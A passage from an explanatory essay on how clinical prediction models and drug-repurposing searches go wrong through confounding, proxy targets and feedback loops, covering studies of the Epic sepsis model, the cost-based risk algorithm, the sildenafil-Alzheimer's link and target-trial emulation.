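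Sicker patients also have more data overall. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received an anaesthetic. Those whom anaesthetists had graded as severely ill had laboratory results on five times as many days as the healthy ones. Researchers who drop patients with sparse records therefore end up with an unusually ill sample. The selection can also create false associations like the one in the ear, nose and throat clinic, as the title of *Healthcare utilization is a collider* indicates:

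illness → use of healthcare ← access to healthcare

Among patients with thick records, for example, living far from a hospital may appear to cause illness.

A model may predict deaths from the timing of tests, but its predictions then depend on staff habits. If a hospital started testing every patient at midnight, a midnight test would no longer suggest that a doctor was worried, and the model would become less accurate even though the patients were the same.

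### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Developers also have to choose what a model should predict. Many American health systems use commercial algorithms to select patients with complex needs for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people a year in the late 2010s. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one at a large academic hospital, comparing 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically put forward anyone with a score in the top 3% for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8.

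The algorithm did not use race as an input. The gap came from its target, the patient's total medical costs in the following year. Sicker people generally cost more, and insurers have good data on costs. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons including poorer access to care, lower trust in it and different treatment by doctors.

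illness → care received → cost

The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. Because it predicted costs accurately, it underestimated how ill Black patients were.

To test this explanation, the researchers trained new models on the hospital's own data, changing only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The second model was somewhat worse at identifying costly patients, since its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%. Doctors had the final say on who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared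 with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, a difference that chance could easily explain.

A better prediction target solves only part of the problem. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that finding the patients who would gain most from a programme is a causal question, and that health systems avoid it by assuming that the neediest patients will gain most. A patient's number of illnesses reflects need better than cost does, but it does not measure how much the patient would benefit from extra nursing.

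### Sepsis alerts and the doctor's suspicion

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, so an alert is most valuable before doctors have noticed the sepsis. Epic's record software served 54% of American patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The company offered hospitals a model that scored each inpatient's risk of sepsis every 20 minutes.

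Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested its first version on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, including 3,766 with sepsis. They used the highest score from each stay before a cut-off time, and compared several cut-offs. The strictest cut-off was the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis, meaning an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

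| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had placed one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria. Most of the model's seemingly early predictions therefore came after doctors had started to act. Antibiotics were among the model's inputs, so a prescription could raise the score directly.

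However, an earlier cut-off also leaves less data, which would make any model less accurate. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the second cut-off and the third, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. By this comparison, the earlier, sparser data could account for more than half of the Epic model's fall, and the rest probably reflects its reliance on orders. Either way, the Epic model gave the Michigan doctors no useful warning. The study covered a single hospital system and one composite definition of sepsis.

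The choice of cut-off may also explain some of the disagreement between studies of this version. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that their AUCs range from 0.47 to 0.83. Epic replied in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* that other organisations had used the same model with different workflows and reported better patient outcomes.

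Epic released a second version in November 2022, which each hospital trains on its own patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists medication and procedures among the model's inputs, so the model can still pick up doctors' suspicion of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 across 227,091 stays in four health systems, with many false alarms. The first version also had an AUC of 0.87 when predictions made at any time until discharge were counted, so the most informative figure for the second would be its AUC before the first order.

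The best evidence for the alerts comes from patients' outcomes. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a 2026 preprint, compared 14,254 stays after one health system switched on the alerts with 86,884 stays before. After the switch, mortality was 1.21%, against an expected 1.82%, and antibiotic use was also lower than expected. The researchers calculated the expected figures with models trained on the earlier patients, so any other change in the hospitals during those months would count as an effect of the alerts. The period with alerts lasted only four months, from August to December, and sepsis was less common in it, which suggests that the patients or the way staff recorded sepsis may have changed.

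### Accurate predictions that do harm

In the radiotherapy example of van Amsterdam and colleagues, an accurate model did harm because doctors acted on it. Retraining a model can hide such harm. Suppose an intensive care unit treats 1,000 patients a year for lung failure with a burdensome machine, and 200 of them are frail. A model correctly predicts that 60% of the frail patients and 20% of the others will die. The unit concludes that treating frail patients is mostly futile and stops offering them the machine. Without it, 80% of them die.

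| | Everyone treated | Frail patients untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 200 frail patients | 120 (60%) | 160 (80%) |
| Deaths among 800 others | 160 (20%) | 160 (20%) |
| All deaths | 280 | 320 |
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The new policy kills 40 more patients a year, and the AUC rises because all 40 had a high predicted risk. A calibration check would reveal a problem, since 80% of frail patients now die rather than the 60% the model forecast. But the usual response to poor calibration is to retrain the model on recent data. The retrained model correctly forecasts 80%, which makes treatment look even more futile. Frail patients no longer get the machine, so the recent records contain no evidence that it helps them.

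In the 2025 version of their paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting, the AUC never falls when a hospital limits a treatment to patients with a good prognosis even though it helps everyone. This holds however accurate the model was beforehand, so testing it at other hospitals first gives no protection. In their simulations, the AUC rose by more than 0.1 in some of the harmful cases. A rise can also reflect better care, because the AUC goes up if a hospital that used to treat everyone now treats only high-risk patients and the low-risk patients do better without the treatment.

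The researchers used no patient data, so they showed that such harm is possible and easy to miss, but not how often it happens. But the conditions for it exist. The researchers cite the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which doctors use to avoid overtreating patients with a poor prognosis. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, to patients with a forecast survival below 10%. If ECMO later improved enough to save some of these patients, the unit would have no way to find out.

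If the pessimists were right, and 80% of the frail patients would have died even with the machine, the records would still show 80% of them dying without it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls a prophecy "operative" if it changes only how the outcome comes about, and "transformative" if it changes the outcome. Both kinds prevent doctors from learning whether the prediction was right. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. That works only if some doctors ignore the model, and the patients they treat may be unusual.

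Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose which doctors or other caregivers can use the model, then compare outcomes between the two groups' patients. In the invented unit, such a trial would measure the extra deaths directly. Regulators plan to monitor models after approval, but the American and European documents that van Amsterdam's team reviewed focus mainly on predictive performance, which improved in the unit as more patients died.

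### Models trained on whole medical histories

The older systems each predicted one outcome, while newer ones forecast many illnesses at once from a person's entire medical history. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents Delphi-2M, which adapts the design of GPT-2, a language model that predicts the next word of a text. Delphi-2M uses a person's earlier diagnoses, age, sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking to predict their next diagnosis and when it will come. It covers more than 1,000 diseases.

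The researchers trained it on 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a research study of British volunteers. Its AUC averaged 0.76 for the next diagnosis and 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead. It matched the usual clinical scores for cardiovascular disease and dementia, but predicted diabetes less well than a single blood test. Its average AUC on the records of 1.93 million Danes, without retraining, was 0.67, slightly below the 0.69 in a comparable British test.

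Shmatko and colleagues also examined what the model had learned about how the data were collected. UK Biobank combines hospital records, general practice records and people's own reports, and some participants lack one or more of these sources. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, the model predicted rates ten times higher, on average, in people who already had another hospital diagnosis. For septicaemia (blood poisoning), which hospitals diagnose in 93% of cases, the predicted rate was eight times higher in people with any other hospital data. Part of this difference is probably real, because people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, but the researchers attribute some of it to the missing sources.

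Recruitment also biased the data. Volunteers had to be alive to join, mostly between ages 40 and 70, so the data contain no deaths before recruitment. Mortality jumps from zero at that point, and a model can wrongly attribute the jump to whatever the study measured that day. The volunteers were also wealthier, better educated and more often white than the British population. The Danish test could not rule out all such biases, because a hospital stay generates further diagnoses in Denmark too, just as a shortcut in a scan can exist at every hospital.

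The researchers warn against reading the model's associations as causes that somebody could act on. For example, one participant's digestive diagnoses raised the predicted risk of pancreatic cancer 19-fold, but some of them may have been early effects of the tumour, in which case treating them would not have prevented it. Pairs of diseases also often raised each other's predicted rates by similar amounts, which would be expected if the diagnoses tended to occur together, but not usually if one disease caused the other.

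Models that use test results have the problem Agniel and colleagues described. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* presents a model of 39 laboratory measurements that uses a second model to fill in missing results. Its developers acknowledge that doctors test sicker patients more often, and that the filled-in data still contain some information about who had which test. They ran control analyses to measure how much this information contributed to the predictions.

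### Where a forecast is enough

Still, many forecasts are useful without any knowledge of causes, because no treatment depends on them. Shmatko and colleagues propose adding up individual forecasts from models like theirs to project how much illness a region or country will face. A health service planning hospital beds needs to know only how many patients will come.

The reply holds for several of the models above. An insurer could have used the cost algorithm to set its budget, since the cost forecasts were about right for both groups. The pneumonia models could have estimated how many deaths to expect under existing care. Even the sepsis scores, when all those up to discharge are counted, might help a hospital find past cases in its records. But each of these forecasts fails if clinical practice changes, for instance if hospitals stop sending patients with asthma to intensive care.

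A forecast of risk can also guide treatment when other evidence has established what the treatment does. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of cholesterol-lowering drugs, which should help everyone to some extent and people at high risk of heart disease most. The drugs' effect is known from trials, so the model only has to estimate each person's risk without the drug. It will underestimate that risk if many of the high-risk people in its training data were already taking the drug.

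Health planners can make treatment decisions without intending to. Shmatko and colleagues hope that regional forecasts will reveal communities with unmet healthcare needs. But people who rarely see a doctor collect few diagnoses, so a model trained on diagnoses may forecast little illness in places that lack doctors. A health service that used those forecasts to allocate clinics would repeat the cost algorithm's error.

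## How can an AI search propose a drug for the wrong reason?

Researchers looking for new uses for existing drugs combine patient records with databases of genes and proteins. In December 2021, a team led by Feixiong Cheng at Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, reported that such a search had identified sildenafil (Viagra) as a candidate for preventing or treating Alzheimer's disease. In insurance records, people who took it had a 69% lower rate of the disease. Later studies of patient records have produced conflicting results on whether the drug has any effect on Alzheimer's.

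### From 1,608 drugs to one

Cheng's team (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) started with a map of the interactions between human proteins. In Alzheimer's disease, two proteins called amyloid and tau build up in the brain. The team marked the genes and proteins involved in each build-up and found the connected groups they form on the map, known as disease modules. In Cleveland Clinic's *Sildenafil Emerges as a Candidate Drug for Alzheimer’s Disease*, Cheng reasons that amyloid and tau together contribute more to the disease than either does alone, so the best drugs should act close to both modules.

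The next step measured how far each drug's targets lie from the modules. Sildenafil blocks PDE5, an enzyme found in blood vessels and some neurons. If PDE5 interacted with a protein that in turn interacted with a member of the tau module, the distance would be two steps. Network studies usually average the shortest distances and compare the result with the distances for randomly chosen proteins:

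z = (drug's distance − average random distance) / standard deviation of random distances

A strongly negative z means that the drug's targets are closer to the disease module than chance would explain.

The team narrowed 1,608 approved drugs to 66, then 21, and finally four. One filter was existing evidence of a link to Alzheimer's, an approach the neuroscientist Catherine Hall called "somewhat circular" in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study identifying sildenafil (Viagra) as a candidate drug*. According to Physician's Weekly, the team then dropped three of the four because too few people took dantrolene or deferoxamine for a check in patient records, and lansoprazole, a stomach-acid drug, might increase the risk of dementia.

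A drug suspected of causing dementia could be among the last four candidates because distance on the map does not show whether a drug would help or harm. *AI-enabled drug repurposing in Alzheimer's disease* (Li and Gozes, 2026) points out that distance also does not show whether the drug reaches the brain or at what stage of the disease it would act.

### The check in insurance records

Fang and colleagues then examined the insurance claims of 7.23 million older Americans from 2012 to 2017. They compared 116,412 sildenafil users with 465,648 non-users who had similar propensity scores, which are estimated probabilities of getting the drug based on age, sex, race and other illnesses. The hazard ratio for Alzheimer's was 0.31 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.39). Sildenafil users' rates of Alzheimer's were also 55% to 65% lower than those of people taking any of four drugs for blood pressure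 or diabetes.

In neurons grown from patients' stem cells, sildenafil reduced an altered tau protein that forms tangles in the brain. However, Jack Auty of the University of Tasmania told the Science Media Centre that the cell experiments used about 100 times the concentration that a pill produces. Fang and colleagues wrote that the association did not establish causality and that a randomised trial would be needed to do so.

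### Who takes sildenafil

Most of the sildenafil users were men with erectile dysfunction. An older man who asks his doctor for sildenafil is probably sexually active or hopes to be, and early Alzheimer's can reduce interest in sex years before diagnosis.

early Alzheimer's → less sexual activity → no sildenafil

This reverse causation could produce a large association by itself. Suppose sildenafil does nothing, and 5% of non-users but only 1% of users have undiagnosed early disease. If doctors diagnose 30% of the people with early disease and 1% of everyone else within six years, then 2.45% of non-users and 1.29% of users get a diagnosis. The drug would appear to cut the risk almost by half.

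Wealth and general health could account for more of the difference. Wealthier people are more likely to get sildenafil and less likely to develop Alzheimer's. Doctors also avoid prescribing the drug to patients who take nitrates for heart disease, so the non-users include those patients.

The four comparator drugs did not solve the problem, because people take them for high blood pressure or diabetes, which are themselves risk factors for dementia. Adjusting for a diagnosis does not capture how severe the condition is. Hall still thought the drug probably had some effect, because users had a lower risk even among people without cardiovascular disease. But sexual activity and wealth could still differ between users and non-users in that group. In the 2023 review *PDE5 inhibitor drugs for use in dementia*, Hainsworth, Arancio and colleagues, including Cheng, concede that the study lacked a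 true active comparator, meaning another drug given for the same condition. They add that wealth, frailty and blood-pressure control could have affected the result.

### Later studies on both sides

In 2022, the DREAM study by Rishi Desai and colleagues used such a comparator. It included only patients with pulmonary arterial hypertension (high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs), and compared those taking sildenafil or its relative tadalafil with those taking another class of drug for the condition, endothelin receptor antagonists. Among more than 13,000 patients, none of four analyses found a significant difference in dementia. NIH's *No association of Viagra and Cialis with reduced Alzheimer's disease risk* (2022) reports that the DREAM researchers attribute the disagreement mainly to how the two studies chose their groups. Since most people take sildenafil for erectile dysfunction,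 users and non-users may differ in ways that researchers cannot adjust for with claims data. Newby (2022), in *Are phosphodiesterase Type 5 inhibitors potential therapies for Alzheimer's disease*, agrees that the earlier study may have found a large effect because it did not restrict itself to one condition.

But DREAM is weak evidence that the drug has no effect. Hainsworth and colleagues say its follow-up lasted about six months, and they consider many of the doses too low to act on the brain. Only about a third of patients with the lung condition survive three years, so few live long enough to develop dementia.

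The comparator may also have been a problem. In *A case-control study of phosphodiesterase-5 inhibitor use and Alzheimer’s disease* (Henry and Pellegrino, 2023), patients with pulmonary hypertension and dementia had 54% lower odds of having taken a PDE5 inhibitor than those without dementia. But their odds of having taken an endothelin receptor antagonist were 63% lower. If both classes prevent dementia, DREAM compared two effective treatments. A simpler explanation is that patients with dementia are less likely to receive either kind of specialist drug.

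Cheng's group repeated its analysis with four new comparison drugs in *Sildenafil as a Candidate Drug for Alzheimer's Disease* (Gohel, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), and sildenafil again looked protective. In Cleveland Clinic's *Sildenafil as an Alzheimer’s Candidate Drug* (2024), Cheng says that doctors use the comparison drugs for high blood pressure or pulmonary hypertension, which should reduce confounding by indication. But that helps only if sildenafil users have the same conditions, and most users in the first study took it for erectile dysfunction.

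*Phosphodiesterase Type 5 Inhibitors in Men With Erectile Dysfunction* (Adesuyan, Jani and colleagues, 2024) reports on 269,725 British men with that diagnosis, of whom 1,119 developed Alzheimer's. Men who started a PDE5 inhibitor had an 18% lower rate of Alzheimer's than those who did not, and the rate was 44% lower among men with 21 to 50 prescriptions. Men who keep renewing a prescription are also likely to have stayed healthy and sexually active, so the larger reduction doesn't necessarily show that more of the drug gives more protection.

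The psychiatrist Robert Howard, who co-wrote the British study, had suspected reverse causation in 2021 and suggested checking for it with longer follow-up, as in the studies of body weight and dementia. When the British team left out the first three years after the men were diagnosed with erectile dysfunction, the hazard ratio rose from 0.82 to 0.93, and its confidence interval included 1. This supports Howard's explanation but doesn't prove it, because the confidence intervals for the two estimates overlap considerably.

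| Study | Users compared with | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Matched non-users | 0.31 (0.25–0.39) |
| Gohel and colleagues, first database | People on spironolactone | 0.46 (0.32–0.66) |
| Gohel and colleagues, second database | People on spironolactone | 0.70 (0.49–1.00) |
| Adesuyan and colleagues | Untreated men with the same diagnosis | 0.82 (0.72–0.93) |
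| Adesuyan and colleagues, after three years | Untreated men with the same diagnosis | 0.93 (0.80–1.08) |

The association is weaker in the British study, where users and non-users had the same condition. Averaging the results would hide this difference. *Sildenafil and risk of Alzheimer disease*, a meta-analysis, pools three studies into a hazard ratio of 0.47, but reports that 98% of the variation between their results is due to something other than chance.

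Genetic evidence also points to no effect. Alcalde‐Herraiz, Woolf and colleagues (2025), in *Phosphodiesterase‐5 Inhibition and Alzheimer's Disease Risk*, used Mendelian randomisation to estimate an odds ratio for Alzheimer's disease of 1.00 (0.96 to 1.04), scaled to the effect of 100 mg of sildenafil on blood pressure. However, they chose the genetic variants for their effect on the PDE5 gene in blood, which may differ from their effect in the brain.

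### The missing trial

Cheng's team announced plans for a randomised trial in 2021. In March 2024 the team was still preparing a pilot study to check whether sildenafil acts on its target in patients' brains. Li and Gozes searched trial registries up to July 2026 and found no randomised trial of sildenafil for Alzheimer's. They call the 69% reduction "implausibly large for an observational estimate".

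*Mixed Results From Phase 3 Data for AR1001 in Alzheimer Disease* (Walters, 2026) describes a large trial of a related PDE5 inhibitor, mirodenafil, which reported in November 2026. In the trial, 1,535 people with early Alzheimer's took the drug or a placebo for a year. Those on the drug declined by 0.11 points less on an 18-point dementia scale, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.40). Among the 604 people who were not taking standard dementia drugs, a group the researchers had specified in advance, the difference was 0.44 points (p = 0.027). If the overall figure is roughly a weighted average of the two groups, then among the other 931 people, those on mirodenafil declined by about 0.1 points more than those on placebo.

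Before the result of the mirodenafil trial was known, Li and Gozes warned that it would neither confirm nor refute the prediction about sildenafil. Mirodenafil is a different molecule, and its developer chose it through conventional laboratory research. The participants already had Alzheimer's, so the trial could not show whether a PDE5 inhibitor prevents the disease.

### Two clues that look like confirmation

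The network score and the insurance claims analysis both supported sildenafil, which made the case for it seem strong, but neither involved giving the drug to some patients and withholding it from similar ones. The score summarises known interactions between proteins, and the claims analysis compared people who had got the drug with people who had not. The cell experiments did test an intervention, but only on cells in a dish.

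Agreement between a network and a second check is also weak evidence that a drug works if useless drugs often pass the second check. Suppose 2 of the 100 drugs on a network's shortlist work. An analysis of insurance claims finds a benefit for both, but also for 30 of the other 98, because healthier people tend to take those 30. Only 2 of the 32 drugs that pass both checks work.

Researchers continue to combine the two methods. Bykova, Danziger and colleagues (2025) used them in *Network‐based prediction and real‐world patient data observation identifies Doxycycline and Irbesartan* to propose an antibiotic and a blood-pressure drug for Alzheimer's. Li and Gozes cite a review of 124 repurposing studies that had proposed 573 drugs for the disease. By July 2026, they could find no computationally chosen repurposed drug that had succeeded in a phase 3 Alzheimer's trial. But nearly all Alzheimer's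 drugs fail (an earlier review counted 98 failed compounds and two successes), so that record does not show that computer searches do worse than other methods.

### Why well-studied genes rank highly

Many newer searches use a knowledge graph, a database of links such as "drug A blocks protein B" and "protein B is involved in disease C". A model learns patterns in these links and predicts new ones between drugs and diseases. But a link may be missing because there is no relationship or because nobody has looked for one. Genes that scientists have studied for decades have many recorded links, so a model can easily connect them to almost any disease.

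Li and Gozes report that researchers have mapped only a minority of human protein interactions, and that the maps are biased towards well-studied proteins and therefore towards the drugs that act on them. Network studies can compare a drug's targets with random proteins that have the same number of links. This corrects for the number of known links but does not add the undiscovered ones.

Language models can have the same bias because they learn from published text. Li and Gozes describe a study that repeatedly asked GPT-4 for the twenty most promising drugs to repurpose for Alzheimer's. The drugs it named most often were already mentioned alongside the disease in papers. The researchers tested ten of them in two collections of patient records, and three were associated with a lower risk. One of the three was losartan, for which the estimates from the two collections were in opposite directions.

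A model biased toward familiar drugs can do well on common tests. For example, one network search ranked memantine and donepezil, which doctors already prescribe for Alzheimer's, among its top candidates. Its developers cited this as a check that the method worked, but a biased model would do the same. Li and Gozes recommend withholding everything published after a certain date, then checking whether the model predicts later discoveries.

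### Laboratory batches and dying cells

Omics methods measure thousands of molecules in a sample at once, such as the activity of every gene. Samples that a laboratory processes together form a batch, and the laboratory's equipment and chemicals affect their measurements in similar ways. If most diseased brains come from one tissue bank and most healthy ones from another, a model can separate them by batch, much as the pneumonia network separated X-rays by hospital. It may then propose drug targets that reflect how a laboratory handled the tissue. Li and Gozes list batch effects among the reasons deep-learning models for Alzheimer's transfer poorly between datasets.

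Even perfectly measured gene activity may reflect the consequences of a disease rather than its causes. Many of the brain samples come from people who died with advanced Alzheimer's. Suppose a gene is active only in neurons, and 30% of the neurons in a sample have died. The gene's total activity will be about 30% lower even if each surviving neuron is unchanged. A drug that raised the gene's activity enough in the surviving neurons would return the total to normal without saving any neurons.

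Signature matching is particularly prone to proposing drugs for the wrong reason. It looks for drugs that shift gene activity in the opposite direction to the disease. Li and Gozes note that nobody has shown in advance that reversing the disease's gene-activity signature helps Alzheimer's patients. The reference data on drugs also come largely from cancer cells, which may respond differently from neurons.

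DRIAD, a related system, learned to predict the stage of Alzheimer's from gene activity measured in brains after death, then scored 80 drugs by their links to the genes it relied on. Such a model can predict the stage from the disease's damage as easily as from its cause. Baricitinib, an arthritis drug, ranked highly and was tested in a small trial. The drug reached the fluid around the brain, but the trial included only seven Alzheimer's patients and had no placebo group, so it could not establish a benefit.

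Signature matching also identified bumetanide, a diuretic, as a possible Alzheimer's drug, and Li and Gozes consider this the most complete example of the approach. Researchers matched the drug to people with a high-risk gene variant, tested it in mice, and found 35% to 75% less Alzheimer's among users in two sets of patient records. But bumetanide was also one of the four comparators in the 2024 study by Gohel and colleagues, and sildenafil users had even less Alzheimer's than bumetanide users. Either bumetanide is very effective and sildenafil is even more so, or at least one of these associations reflects who takes the drug rather than the drug's effect.

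## How does target-trial emulation avoid the usual errors?

How protective sildenafil looked depended on whom researchers compared its users with. Target-trial emulation makes the choice of comparison group explicit. Before analysing any records, researchers write the protocol for the randomised trial they would have liked to run, called the target trial. They then work out how closely the records allow them to follow it.

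Hernán and Robins (2016), in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, explain the method by asking whether hormone therapy with oestrogen plus progestin after the menopause changes a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer. Their protocol has seven parts.

| Part of the protocol | In the ideal trial | With existing records |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Women up to five years past menopause, with no history of cancer and no hormone therapy in the past two years | The same rules, using only information from before follow-up starts; at least two years of earlier records for each woman |
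| Treatment strategies | Start the hormones now and continue unless a serious illness such as a heart attack occurs, or take none | The same strategies under ordinary care, with no placebo and no enforced tablet-taking |
| Assignment | At random, with the women aware of their group | By what each woman actually did at the start, with adjustment for confounders |
| Follow-up | From randomisation until breast cancer, death, loss of contact or five years | From the moment an eligible woman starts the hormones or does not, with the same end points |
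| Outcome | Breast cancer diagnosed by a cancer specialist | Diagnosis codes, checked against a sample of full medical records |
| Causal contrast | The effect of being assigned to a strategy (intention-to-treat) and of following it (per-protocol) | The effect of starting the hormones, and of following the strategy |
| Analysis plan | Comparison of five-year risks, with adjustment for dropout and for stopping treatment | The same, plus adjustment for differences between the groups at the start |

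Researchers often have to change the middle column to fit the right-hand one. If the ideal trial would exclude women whose mammograms show calcium deposits, but the insurance records show only that a mammogram took place, they have to settle for a trial that admits such women. They cannot remove every difference. Doctors know who takes hormones and may look harder for breast cancer in those women, which would raise the number of diagnoses even if the hormones were harmless.

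### Why everything must start at once

In a randomised trial, staff confirm that a patient is eligible, assign a treatment and start counting outcomes all at almost the same moment, known as time zero. Medical records contain no such moment, so researchers must choose one.

Suppose that a drug does nothing. Of 1,000 patients with a disease, 100 die in the first year. Half of the 900 survivors then start the drug, and 10% of each half die in the second year. A researcher who looks back over both years and sorts the patients by whether they ever took the drug gets this result:

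| Patients | Number | Deaths | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever users | 450 | 45 | 10% |
| Others | 550 | 145 | 26% |

The useless drug seems to cut deaths by more than 60%. All 100 first-year deaths were counted among the non-users, because a patient had to survive that year to become a user. The users' first year is immortal time, follow-up during which a patient classed as treated could not, by definition, have had the outcome. Adjusting for confounders would not help, because the patients who started the drug were no healthier than the other survivors.

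The correct design starts follow-up at the end of the first year, when the survivors either begin the drug or do not. After that, 45 of the 450 people who begin the drug die, as do 45 of the 450 who do not, so the difference disappears. The design leaves out the 100 early deaths because they happened before anyone could have been assigned to either group.

The same mistake can be less obvious. Hernán, Sauer and colleagues (2016), in *Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries*, imagine a study of aspirin after surgery for colon cancer. If the study counts only patients who fill three prescriptions as aspirin users, and filling three takes a year, every user must have survived that year. If follow-up starts at diagnosis but the study includes only patients who are alive a month after surgery, no participant can die between those two points.

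These errors are common in published research. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 200 observational drug studies, more than three-quarters of which had at least one avoidable bias from a badly chosen time zero. The paper also describes a study in which people who had taken statins for over four years had 77% lower odds of lung cancer than non-users. That study classified people by how long they eventually took the drug and included people already taking it at the start. An emulation that compared people starting statins with people not starting them found a hazard ratio for cancer of 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.05), in line with randomised trials.

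In another example from Hansford and colleagues, the hazard ratio for a chemotherapy used in ovarian cancer was 0.56 with immortal time and 1.12 without it. They chose these examples to illustrate the biases, so the examples do not show how often an emulation gives the right answer.

### Strategies that look the same at first

If follow-up starts at the end of the first year, the result applies to patients who have survived that long. A doctor may instead want to know at diagnosis whether to plan on giving the drug a year later. The strategies to compare are then "start the drug at one year if still alive" and "never start it", and on the day of diagnosis all 1,000 patients' data are consistent with both.

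Researchers can handle this by cloning. They put a copy of every patient's record in each of the two groups. When a patient stops following one group's strategy, researchers censor the copy in that group, meaning they stop counting its follow-up. They then give extra weight to the remaining copies of similar patients to make up for the censored ones.

With the inert drug, 100 copies in each group die in the first year. Each of these early deaths counts against both strategies, so it favors neither. At one year, the researchers censor 450 of the 900 surviving copies in the "start" group, because those patients did not start. The other 450 count double, so their 45 deaths in the second year count as 90. The total is 190 deaths per 1,000, or 19%, and the same calculation gives 19% in the "never" group.

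Cloning also lets researchers allow patients some time to begin a treatment, as doctors do in practice. Hernán, Sauer and colleagues give the example of a database in which five patients start aspirin exactly at time zero and 5,000 start within the next three months. A study of the strategy "start within three months" can use all of them. But because both groups contain the same people at the start, the method can estimate only the effect of following a strategy, not the effect of being assigned to it.

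Patients do not stop following a treatment strategy at random, so the weights have to reflect why they stop. With epoetin, a drug for anaemia, a patient's haemoglobin level influences whether doctors give the next dose, and earlier doses influence the haemoglobin level. If researchers ignore haemoglobin, it confounds the comparison, but adjusting for it in an ordinary regression removes part of the drug's effect. Weighting avoids both problems by changing how much each patient counts at each point in time, but it needs a record of every measurement that guided the doctors.

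Hansford and colleagues report a case in which this approach changed the result. Observational studies had suggested that a shorter course of chemotherapy after colon cancer surgery worsened survival, while a randomised trial found little difference. Patients who die early cannot complete the longer course, so the studies had counted them in the shorter one. One set of records gave a hazard ratio of 3.33 when analysed that way, and 0.96, the same as the trial's, when analysed with cloning, censoring and weighting. The emulation's confidence interval ran from 0.43 to 2.14, so the exact match is weaker evidence than it appears.

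### New users and active comparators

Many older studies compared people already taking a drug, called prevalent users, with people who had never taken it. If a drug causes heart attacks in its first few months, the people most prone to them may have had one or stopped the drug before such a study begins, leaving those who tolerate it. No trial could assign people to have already taken a drug safely for years, so this comparison does not match any decision a patient could make.

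A new-user design includes only people who have gone a set period, often a year or two, without the drug before starting it, and follows them from the day they start. For people already taking the drug, the useful question is whether to stop, and researchers can study this by emulating a trial that compares stopping with continuing.

People who never start a drug have no obvious starting day. A woman who could have begun hormone therapy at any time between the ages of 52 and 62 was eligible in each of 120 months. Researchers can pick one of those months at random, or emulate a new trial every month and enter her in each one she qualifies for. *Contemporary menopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a Swedish study from 2024, pooled a series of such trials into 50.7 million "person-trials". Because the same women appear many times, researchers have to account for the repetition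 when they calculate confidence intervals.

A new-user study can also use an active comparator, which the first sildenafil study lacked. *Comparative effectiveness of ACE inhibitors vs. angiotensin receptor blockers* (Charpignon, 2025) describes an emulation that tests whether one class of blood-pressure drug leads to more dementia than another. Everyone in it is at least 50, has high blood pressure and is starting one of the two classes for the first time. Doctors decided to treat the people in both groups, which removes much of the confounding by indication. The emulation also counts death without dementia as a separate outcome, because a drug that killed patients early would otherwise appear to prevent dementia. Like the DREAM study of sildenafil, however, it would miss any benefit that the two classes share equally.

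### Weights in place of a coin toss

Even new users of two similar drugs may differ in age, other illnesses and much else. The adjustment formula from the invented hospital compares patients group by group, but with dozens of confounders hardly any two patients share the same combination. The propensity score, which Fang and colleagues used to match sildenafil users with non-users, reduces all the recorded confounders to a single number, the patient's estimated probability of treatment:

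e(z) = P(X = 1 | Z = z)

Here X = 1 means that the patient got the drug, and Z stands for the confounders. Instead of matching, researchers can weight each patient by the inverse of the probability of the treatment that the patient actually got:

weight = 1 / e(z) for treated patients

weight = 1 / (1 − e(z)) for untreated patients

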